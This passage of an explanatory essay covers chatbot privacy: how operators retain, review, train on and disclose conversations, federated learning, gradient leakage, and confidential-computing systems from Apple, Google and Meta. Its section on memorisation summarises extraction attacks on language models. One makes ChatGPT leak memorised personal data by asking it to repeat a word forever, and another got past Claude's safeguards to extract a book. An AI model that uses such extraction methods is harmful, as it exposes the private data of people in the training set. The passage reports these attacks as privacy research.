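The choice of operator therefore matters as much as the choice between device and data centre, but people rarely store data in only one of the two. A photograph that a phone uploads for recognition usually stays on the phone as well, so the user bears the risks of the phone, the operator and every contractor who receives a copy. An upload can reduce the total risk only if it replaces the local copy. Even then the phone usually stays signed in, although the operator can sign a stolen phone out remotely. An online copy also protects the owner from losing the photograph altogether, a benefit separate from any change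 in the risk of exposure.

An average also does not show whether losses are concentrated. Someone who obtains 25 million conversations at once can search them for everyone who asked about an abortion or criticised a government. Thieves with 25 million separate phones could do this only by pooling what they stole. A concentrated loss can therefore be worse than the same number of scattered ones, and this is the strongest form of the argument about a single point of failure.

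The count should also give more weight to sensitive records and to records that a hostile person has probably read. A full conversation about suicide matters more than a chat title, and a transcript containing an address matters more than one without a name.

Researchers could estimate the device side by asking a random sample of people each year about stolen and infected devices, and checking some of the devices for malware their owners had missed. For the central side, they would need operators to publish how many people each exposure affected and how many records were exposed per person. Operators can lower r by deleting data as soon as they have answered the request. Notion believed that Fireworks was doing this, and learned that it wasn't only after the theft.

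## What happens to private data after it is uploaded

Fireworks broke its promise to Notion before the theft, so Notion's customers would have lost control of their chats even if excellent security had kept the thieves out.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a new medical diagnosis and whether to tell an employer. The operator decides how long to keep the conversation. Until the operator deletes it, staff or contractors may read it, the operator may train a later model on it, and a court or the police may demand a copy. The American health privacy law HIPAA would restrict what a doctor could do with notes of the same conversation, but it generally doesn't cover a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public.

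### How long operators keep conversations

The Stanford study *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found that some keep chats indefinitely. Operators also change their rules. In 2025 Anthropic extended the time it keeps consumer chats from 30 days to five years for users who let it train on their chats.

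OpenAI normally kept a ChatGPT conversation until the user deleted it, then removed it from its servers within 30 days. A lawsuit interrupted this. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and feared that users who had obtained articles this way would delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise delete.

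The order covered free and paid personal accounts, so a user who deleted a conversation in June 2025 could not have made OpenAI erase it on the usual schedule. It did not affect OpenAI's large business customers or developers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the demand conflicted with the company's privacy commitments to its users. OpenAI appealed, and said it stored the chats separately and let only a small legal and security team see them. Its duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it kept those it had set aside since April.

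According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, the publishers then asked for the logs of 120 million conversations, which OpenAI negotiated down to 20 million. OpenAI argued that 99.99% of these had nothing to do with the case, but the court ordered it to produce them with identifying details removed. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with so many passages blacked out that the court called it unusable.

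In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also alleged that before the lawsuit OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations to assess possible copyright infringement (Сизов). OpenAI had told the court that searching its chats would be burdensome and raise privacy concerns. In November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

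If the publishers are right about the database, OpenAI was using its customers' conversations for legal research without their knowledge. Removing names reduces the harm, but the author can sometimes still be identified, as with the stolen Notion transcripts.

### Who reads them

The best-documented cases of staff listening to users come from voice assistants. Bloomberg's *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* (Day, Turner and Drozdiak, 2019) described thousands of employees and contractors who transcribed recordings from Echo speakers, some of them up to 1,000 clips in a shift. The work had an ordinary technical purpose, since speech recognisers learn from recordings with correct transcripts. Amazon said it annotated only an extremely small sample and reviewers could not directly identify the speaker, but Bloomberg saw a screenshot that showed a clip's account number, the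 customer's first name and the device's serial number.

Later that year a contractor told The Guardian that people who graded recordings from Apple's Siri regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. The Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 recordings from Google's assistant and judged that the assistant had made 153 of them by accident, without anyone saying the command that starts it.

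Apple replied that graders heard less than 1% of daily Siri requests and did not see the user's Apple ID. A small share of requests can still affect most users. Suppose graders heard one randomly chosen request in 1,000, a tenth of Apple's upper limit. Someone who made ten requests a day, or 3,650 a year, would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.999^3650) of having at least one heard that year. If graders heard one request in 10,000, the chance would still be 31%.

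Apple suspended the programme, apologised, and began asking users for permission first. In January 2025 it agreed to pay 95 million dollars to settle a lawsuit over accidental recordings, and a year later Google agreed to pay 68 million in a similar case. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and since neither case went to trial, no court decided whether the listening was illegal.

Chatbot companies also use reviewers. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies read millions of conversations without consent. OpenAI has disclosed in its help pages that authorised staff and service providers may look at chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or improve its models, so the dispute is partly about whether a notice that few people read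 counts as consent.

Companies may also keep data that human reviewers have seen, even after the user deletes it. In its 2025 privacy notice for the Gemini apps, Google told users that it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, separately from their accounts, and that deleting their history does not remove them. It advised users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

### Conversations as training data

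All six developers in the Stanford study appear to train on their users' chats by default. Four also appear to train on children's chats and on customer data from their other products. The researchers assessed each company's policies using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. They had no access to the training data, so their findings cover only what the policies allow. They also criticise the policies for often omitting essential information.

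Operators usually reply that users can turn off training on their conversations. This protects only people who find the setting, and it mainly affects later training. Once a company has trained a model on a conversation, it cannot find the conversation in the parameters and take it out, because each example slightly changes a very large number of them. The reliable way to remove its influence is to train the model again without it, which is too expensive to do for one person.

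Business customers usually get better terms, since OpenAI, Anthropic and others do not train on these customers' data without their agreement. An employee who discusses a diagnosis on an employer's account may therefore be better protected from the AI company than on a personal account, but less protected from the employer.

### How a model can repeat its training data

Training on a conversation is a privacy risk partly because the model can memorise specific details from it as well as learn general patterns. A language model learns by raising the probability of each token in its training text, given the tokens before it. For most text, it does this best by learning grammar, facts and style. No general rule helps predict a phone number, so the model can reduce its error only by memorising the number.

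Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested whether outsiders could recover such text in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They had the largest version of GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages, then looked for passages that the model found suspiciously easy. Their basic measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens in the passage, and p is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the earlier ones. A low perplexity means that the model predicted the passage well. However, a passage that repeats one word 100 times also has a low perplexity. One remedy was to compare perplexity with the size of the passage after file compression. Repetitive passages compress well, unlike lists of phone numbers, so text that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict probably came from the training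 data.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" tested 18 combinations of methods for generating and ranking passages from GPT-2. It checked 100 passages from each combination, first by searching the web and then, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. Of the 1,800 passages, 604 contained memorised text, including 67 of the 100 from the best combination. Among the memorised passages, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details. GPT-2 also repeated some sequences that occurred in only one training document.

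OpenAI had published GPT-2's parameters and had not trained the model to refuse requests. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023) attacked ChatGPT. They asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it sometimes broke off and produced unrelated text, some of which matched web pages word for word for at least 50 tokens. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. Nearly 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI blocked this kind of request but did not change the model's parameters.

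Later models still memorise training data. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 77% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96%, but only after the researchers got around its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. All four companies have since released newer models, which these figures don't cover.

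A model is much less likely to reproduce a private conversation than a bestseller, because web pages repeat a famous novel's text many times. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Removing duplicates therefore protects people considerably. But users also create duplicates, for example by pasting the same address, signature or draft into dozens of conversations. These experiments recovered text from books and the web, and none extracted one user's chat for another user.

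A developer can guarantee a limit on memorisation with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single passage can influence the model much. For any possible result of training, the method guarantees that

P(result with the passage) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. In 2025 Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, with ε at most 2 for passages of 1,024 tokens. Including a passage in the training data could therefore make a given result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the allowance δ. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model was only about as capable as non-private models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers each passage separately, so it is weaker for someone whose details appear in hundreds of them.

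### Unpublished research shared with Claude

In autumn 2026, a dispute over a biological discovery centred on whether a company had trained its model on a user's conversations. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model, Claude, had found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 copies of Claude had searched a DNA database for 21 hours. The system combines a known kind of enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA, and its function is still unknown.

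The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and that the team knew about the repeats more than a year before the announcement but had not published. The team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

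According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account and calls the two results "essentially the same finding". He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that prior scientific knowledge and human direction played a larger part in the search than Anthropic's description suggests.

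Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. As evidence of how the search worked, its scientists Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report from the session records, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that Claude examined the DNA sequences directly and recognised the unusual repeats. They traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general.

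These records support Anthropic's account of how Claude noticed the pattern, but they can't rule out that training influenced it. A model that had read about repeats beside this enzyme might be more likely to look there, and would still examine the sequences. Independent discovery is also quite plausible, because the viral DNA was in a database that other scientists could search. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems.

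Anthropic's denial goes further than its policy requires, since the policy has let it train on consumer chats since 2025 unless the user objects. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Recul reports which setting Mestre had chosen. Anthropic could search its training data for his drafts and let an independent examiner check the result. It could also rerun the search that led to the discovery, using a model trained before he uploaded the drafts. If that model found the same system, the uploads could not explain the discovery.

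Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) describes a similar dispute over a mathematical proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether work he and Levent Alpöge had done with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, had contributed to a result OpenAI announced. OpenAI said its investigation had ruled out their recent use of Codex as a source. In both disputes, the company that denies using the data also holds the records that could be used to check its denial.

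Mistrust can drive users away even if both companies are right. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre is giving up Claude altogether.

### Courts and police

An operator that keeps conversations may have to disclose them. In October 2025 Thomas Brewster of Forbes reported the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data. American investigators were looking for the administrator of child-abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about two harmless ChatGPT prompts. They asked OpenAI to identify the account behind the prompts. OpenAI supplied data, but the investigators had already identified a suspect in other ways.

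Such requests were rare at first. OpenAI reported that in the second half of 2024 it received 71 government requests for user data and disclosed data on 132 accounts. About 300 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so that was roughly one account in two million. By August 2026, The Washington Post was describing "a growing number of Americans" whose chats had become public in court, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). Both the police and opponents in civil lawsuits can seek these chats.

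A court can also make the company reveal a user's chats when the company is the defendant. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed five students and an education assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned an account linked to the killer in June 2025 for violent content, but a second one stayed active. The province and the victims' families sued OpenAI for negligence, and OpenAI asked the court to keep the chat logs secret. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the police investigation and an American law on stored communications. A federal judge ruled against OpenAI and scheduled the release of the logs, with narrow redactions, for 8 December 2026.

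The public interest in those logs is strong, because the families can hardly judge what OpenAI knew without them. But the same legal process applies to ordinary disputes. If the person with the diagnosis later sued the employer for unfair dismissal, the employer's lawyers could ask for the conversation. A user who discusses a legal problem with a chatbot also lacks the protection of talking to a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a New York judge held that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose them to the authorities.

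If the conversation were kept only on the owner's phone, nobody else would have a copy to disclose without the owner's knowledge. A judge could still order the owner to produce it, and the police could still seize the phone with a warrant.

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to anyone who processes the personal data of people in the European Union. A company must have a legal basis for each use of the data, collect it for a stated purpose, and keep it no longer than that purpose requires. People can ask for a copy of their data, object to some uses and, under certain conditions, have the data erased. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

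AI companies often rely on "legitimate interests" rather than consent as their legal basis for using personal data, which means they must show a real need for the data and weigh it against people's rights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests could justify training. It also said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data is insignificant. Extraction experiments therefore matter legally, because a model that repeats personal details remains subject to the GDPR.

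In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts on the basis of legitimate interest. That November the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. Italy's fine against OpenAI might have led to a ruling on training with personal data, but a Rome court annulled it over jurisdiction.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Under the "third-party doctrine", which the Supreme Court set out in cases about bank and telephone records in the 1970s, people lose much of their constitutional protection for information they give to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the court made an exception, requiring police to get a warrant for a week or more of mobile phone location records. It called the decision narrow and did not decide how far the exception reaches. The Stored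 Communications Act of 1986 also restricts what some online services may disclose, but Congress wrote it with email and remote data storage in mind, not chatbots.

State and consumer law fill some of the gaps. California lets residents see and delete personal data that larger companies hold. In June 2026 New York's attorney general demanded records of how OpenAI handles personal and health information (王, 2026, *即将上市之际 OpenAI再收传票*). OpenAI said it took the states' concerns seriously and would work with them constructively.

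### What users can check

In 2019, users learned about the listeners from staff who talked to reporters, and the publishers learned about OpenAI's database from an engineer's sworn testimony. Users would not have found either in an app's settings. A user who deletes a conversation cannot tell whether copies remain in backups, a reviewer's queue or a contractor's files.

A deletion button also may not remove all of a user's data. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and had sometimes kept the written transcripts when parents asked for deletion. Amazon paid 25 million dollars to settle and denied breaking the law. In Europe a person can request a copy of any data the operator still holds after a deletion. This may reveal that a careless operator kept some, but the operator compiles the answer, so a dishonest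 one could leave data out.

Zero-retention contracts give stronger protection. The 2025 preservation order is good evidence, because OpenAI had no stored chats to preserve for customers with such contracts. A large customer can also demand an audit, or sue if the operator breaks the agreement. But Fireworks had made the same promise to Notion, and operators may define "zero" differently. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention Now Includes Storing Data* (2026), an article on a machine-run site, cites two Anthropic documents that describe a product as zero retention and also describe storing data. This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke a contract, but it is a reason to read the terms closely.

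The operators' best reply to most users is that people have billions of conversations with chatbots, and there are few documented cases of someone being harmed because an operator reviewed, trained on or disclosed one. The risk falls mainly on people with something at stake, such as a lawsuit, a criminal investigation or an unpublished discovery. But known cases are a poor guide to the total, because most people harmed this way would never find out. An applicant who lost a job because of something a reviewer had passed on would have no reason to suspect the chatbot.

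An independent audit can help when users cannot check for themselves how an operator handles their data. The auditor can inspect the storage settings, follow test conversations through the system, and check that they are deleted on time. But the auditor sees the servers only on particular days, and the operator can change the software afterwards.

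## The view that servers can compute without exposing raw data

Users depend less on audits if the operator cannot read their data. During training, the operator can leave the data on people's devices and collect only changes to the model. During inference, the request usually has to reach the server, so the aim is to stop everyone, including the operator's own staff, from reading it there.

### Federated averaging

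Federated learning mostly relies on a method called federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). Training proceeds in rounds of three steps:

1. The server picks a group of devices and sends each of them the current model.
2. Each device trains the model on its own data for a while and ends up with a slightly different copy.
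3. The devices send back their copies, or just the differences from the original, and the server averages them into a new model for the next round.

Devices with more data count for more in the average. For each parameter, the server computes

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

where wₖ is the parameter's value on device k after local training, nₖ is the number of examples on that device, and n is the number of examples on all the devices together. Suppose a parameter starts the round at 0.50 and three phones take part:

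| Phone | Examples | Value after local training | Share of the examples | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| B | 300 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| C | 600 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

The new value is 0.51. A plain average would have given about 0.52, because phone A would have counted as much as phone C.

Chips in a data centre can exchange results after every small training step, but phones training this way would need thousands of exchanges over slow connections. McMahan and colleagues had each device take many steps between exchanges, which cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 10 to 100 in simulations. With each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays on its own simulated device, a model learning to predict the next character of text needed 41 exchanges instead of 3,906.

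The saving was only about threefold in a test where most devices held handwritten examples of two of the ten digits. Real data also differ from person to person, though usually less sharply. Sattler and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the problem was still largely unsolved.

Google uses the method in Gboard, its phone keyboard, which suggests the next word as people type. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard and colleagues, 2018) describes training a network of 1.4 million parameters on 1.5 million phones. The phones took part only while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, and training took 3,000 rounds over four to five days. The network predicted words at least as well as one Google had trained on its servers with text that some users had agreed to share.

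### What a model update gives away

An update can reveal the data behind it, even though it contains only numbers for adjusting the model. For example, a unit in the first layer of a network might multiply two inputs by two parameters and add a third parameter, the bias. Training changes the bias in proportion to an error signal, g, and changes each of the other parameters in proportion to g times its input. If g is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.2 and 0.9, the changes to the bias and the other two parameters are in the ratio 0.50 to 0.10 to 0.45. Dividing the last two numbers by the first gives the inputs, 0.2 and 0.9.

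This works exactly for one training example. With many examples the changes add up, and the division gives a blend of the inputs. But Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker can recover small groups of images by starting from random noise and adjusting it until it produces the same update. Text can be easier to recover. A simple language model looks up each word in a table with one row per word, and training changes only the rows it looked up. A change in the row for "chemotherapy" therefore shows that somebody typed that word.

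Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server and lets it see only their total. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the example above, the phones' changes multiplied by their numbers of examples are +10 for A, −30 for B and +30 for C, which add up to +10. Suppose A and B agree on 57, A and C on 20, and B and C on 81. The server then receives

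- 10 + 57 + 20 = 87 from A
- −30 − 57 + 81 = −6 from B
- 30 − 20 − 81 = −71 from C

These also add up to 10. The server divides by the 1,000 examples, gets 0.01, and reaches the same new value of 0.51 without learning any one phone's contribution. Real systems draw the secret numbers from a fixed range and wrap sums around at its end, as a clock does, so each masked number looks random.

Phones often drop out halfway through a round, and then the secret numbers that mask their data no longer cancel. In the protocol from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz et al., 2017), each phone therefore gives the others encrypted fragments of its secrets. If enough phones remain, they can supply the fragments the server needs to remove the leftover masks. With 1,024 users each sending about a million numbers, the protocol used 1.73 times as much traffic as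 sending the numbers unprotected.

Secure aggregation protects a person only if the group contains other real people. A dishonest operator could fill the group with fake phones whose updates it already knows, then subtract those updates from the total to reveal the person's own. The total can also contain something that only one person typed, and the model might memorise it.

Differential privacy addresses the memorisation problem. Each phone shrinks its update if it exceeds a fixed size, and the server adds enough random noise to the total to hide the effect of any one phone. The noise stays the same size however many phones take part, so it disturbs the average less in a larger group. The guarantee has the same form as the one for VaultGemma, a Google language model trained with differential privacy, but it covers everything on one device rather than a single passage.

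The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. In 2022 Google described a Spanish-language keyboard model with an ε of about 9, which allows one person's data to make some result up to around 8,000 times as likely. VaultGemma's limit was about 7.4 times. These are worst cases, and real leaks are probably far smaller, but an ε of 9 guarantees little by itself. Google also adds the noise on its own servers, so users have to trust it to do so.

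Google has begun to combine this approach with protected servers. Slides from a 2026 USENIX conference describe a system in which phones send data to a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading the data inside. A language model there analyses the data, and the system releases only totals that meet its conditions for anonymity.

### Why large language models still train in one place

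Sattler and colleagues point out that without compression, every update is as large as the model. The keyboard network is 1.4 megabytes at one byte per parameter. A phone uploading at 10 megabits per second would need 31 hours to send one update for a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

Sattler and colleagues describe ways to compress the updates that phones send to the server. Because the server averages many updates, the errors from rough compression largely cancel, and each phone can send much less data. But a phone would still need enough memory to train the model.

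Developers also have little reason to distribute this kind of training to protect privacy. Language models learn mostly from web pages, which developers have already copied. Keeping the text in one place lets them remove duplicates, filter out bad material and investigate faults. In federated learning they cannot inspect the examples, and secure aggregation makes it harder to notice a participant who sends a deliberately harmful update.

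Researchers have made progress on training models across distant machines, using methods closely related to federated averaging. In 2025 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* that they could train models with billions of parameters to similar quality using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The same year the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that it had improved with reinforcement learning on machines in several parts of the world.

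*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), the training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. This is about one and a half times the computation used to train GPT-3, but only a few per cent of the public estimates for GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

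These results weaken the argument that large models can be trained only inside one building. They do little for the privacy of phone users, because the participants ran data-centre graphics chips and the training text was public. Federated learning has been most useful for small models trained on data that people would not want to upload, such as what they type.

### One request through Private Cloud Compute

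A server normally needs to read a request to run a model on it, which rules out ordinary end-to-end encryption. Apple instead makes one locked-down server, which it calls a node, the only recipient able to decrypt the request. For example, an iPhone might send a request to a node when someone asks it to summarise a long email about a medical diagnosis and the task is too demanding for the phone's own model.

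The phone combines the text, the name of the requested model and a few settings into a request. It leaves the user's identity out of the routing information and attaches a single-use token to show that the request is legitimate. Apple signs these tokens without seeing them in their final form, a technique called a blind signature, so it can't later match a token to a customer. The request also travels through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.

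Apple's load balancer, which spreads requests over the nodes, gives the phone a small set of them. Before sending any content, the phone checks that each node has a valid certificate and requests proof of what software it is running. A security chip in the node, the Secure Enclave, protects the node's keys. The node returns a signed fingerprint of its software, a short number computed from the code that changes if the code changes. This kind of proof is called remote attestation.

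The phone compares the fingerprint with a public log of approved software. If the fingerprint is in the log, the phone encrypts the request so that only the nodes it has checked can decrypt it. The load balancer and the relay pass the request on but cannot read it.

A node decrypts the email, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in remotely, and the node can send out only log entries of types that Apple specified in advance. The node also generates new random keys for its disk each time it restarts, so anything accidentally left there becomes unreadable. If Apple received a court order like the one that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats, there would be no stored conversations on the node to preserve.

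Outsiders can inspect the software. Apple promised to publish every version that runs in production, and nobody can remove a version from the log without being detected. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can run the node software on a Mac, read the source code of some important parts, and earn up to a million dollars for reporting a flaw.

If Apple secretly added software to copy people's emails, it would have to record the software's fingerprint in the log, or phones would not send data to the servers running it. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a fingerprint, so a harmful version could run for weeks before anyone outside could examine it. The log deters misconduct by making it permanently discoverable, but does not prevent it.

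Apple also planned for someone breaking into a node. Each phone encrypts its request for only a few nodes, and the load balancer has no information about who sent it, so an attacker can't steer a particular person's requests to a compromised machine. An attacker who controlled one node in 1,000 would see roughly one request in 1,000. Over a year, that would still include something from most frequent users, by the same arithmetic as for Siri's graders.

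Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports a serious flaw in the system. The security researcher Drinor Selmanaj exploited a mistake in a server's startup checks and could write files with the highest level of access. Selmanaj then redirected data related to the server's AI requests to another machine. Apple paid $150,000 for the report. The case shows that outsiders can find real faults in the system, and that a node can have such a fault while phones still trust it.

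In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where the nodes use Nvidia graphics processors and Intel processors. Phones still trust only nodes running software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a public ledger of the hardware. For the most sensitive components it requires attestations based on chips from at least two independent manufacturers, so stealing one manufacturer's keys would not be enough to forge them. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built open-source software for the underlying machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

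### Google's and Meta's systems

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) names two early uses on Pixel phones: suggestions from the Magic Cue feature and summaries of recordings in more languages. The system broadly resembles Apple's, using anonymous tokens and relays run by other companies, and deleting data after each session.

The main difference at launch was who checked the servers. An iPhone compares a node's software with a public log, whereas a Pixel checked that the server had access to a particular key. Google's internal systems let a server use that key only after verifying the server themselves. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says Google published fingerprints of the server software but left outside inspection of the attestation for future releases.

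Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, and that user data could be exposed only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it. They considered this remaining risk unavoidable because the company that designs a chip can always build in a way to copy data out of it. They spent 100 person-days on the review but did not examine the phone apps or AMD's trusted execution environments, on which part of the system relies.

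Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that by September 2026 Google had published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of another independent audit. Pogorelec adds that phones will be able to verify the software before sending personal data, which would bring Google closer to Apple's design.

Google also plans to let the system remember things between sessions, which Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) presents as a way to use the same memory on several devices. Google would store each user's information in encrypted form, with the keys only on the user's devices, and a protected server would decrypt it briefly to answer a request. Until now, someone who broke into a server could see only the requests it was handling, but with this memory they could also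 see whatever part of a person's history the server had decrypted.

Protection for Google's AI chips is still developing. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes the TPU 8tx, a system from November 2026 that AMD and Google call the first cloud system of its kind with hardware-enforced protection. Google offers it to businesses and governments but has not yet published important security details.

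Meta announced its version, Private Processing, in April 2025. WhatsApp promises users end-to-end encryption, so Meta could not summarise their messages on ordinary servers without breaking that promise. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* describes a trusted execution environment as one where outsiders can't read or alter the data or change the code. Meta uses AMD processors to create these environments and Nvidia graphics processors to run the models. Cloudflare keeps the public log of approved software, so Meta can't rewrite the log on its own.

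Before the launch, Meta had the security firm Trail of Bits look for faults. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious. In one, the server read some settings after it had taken the software's fingerprint, so an insider could have used those settings to load malicious code while phones still saw the correct fingerprint. Another allowed an attacker who broke into a server once to impersonate it indefinitely by replaying its old attestation.

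Meta fully fixed 16 issues before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits blames the implementation rather than the idea of trusted execution, but expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

In May 2026 Meta used the system for Incognito Chat, a private mode for its AI assistant. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reports Meta's claim that nobody, including Meta, can see these conversations. Web searches are an exception. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026), the model may send search engines up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, from outside the protected area. Meta does not link the queries to the user, but a query that long can include the name of a disease and a town. Users can see the queries and turn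 searching off.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 2024 | November 2025 | April 2025 |
| Chips that run the model | Apple's own; Nvidia's in Google's data centres | Google's own | Nvidia's |
| What the phone checks | Software against a public log | At launch, a key that Google controls | Software against a log kept by Cloudflare |
| Data kept after the session | None | None; encrypted memory planned | None |
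| Reported weakness | Flaw in start-up checks, 2026 | Google as a whole could override the protections | Some graphics-chip memory and links unencrypted; web searches leave the protected area |

In all three systems, the company runs the model on its own servers but gives up the chance to learn from the requests, so wanting the data can't be the reason these features run there. However, PPC Land reports that Meta decided in 2025 to use people's ordinary conversations with its AI to personalise advertising, so it has given up the data only where a protected feature applies.

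### Attacks on the hardware

A trusted execution environment keeps data encrypted in the server's main memory, and the processor decrypts them only inside the chip. In autumn 2025, university researchers in Europe and the United States published several attacks on the versions made by AMD and Intel. The attacker needs physical access to the server to place a small, inexpensive device between the processor and the memory, where it can observe or redirect the encrypted traffic. Some of the researchers recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one.

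Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop somebody who can physically tamper with the machine, and that customers should keep their servers in secure buildings. This is a reasonable answer if the danger is a remote hacker, but less reassuring if it is the operator, which owns the building and employs the people who can open the server.

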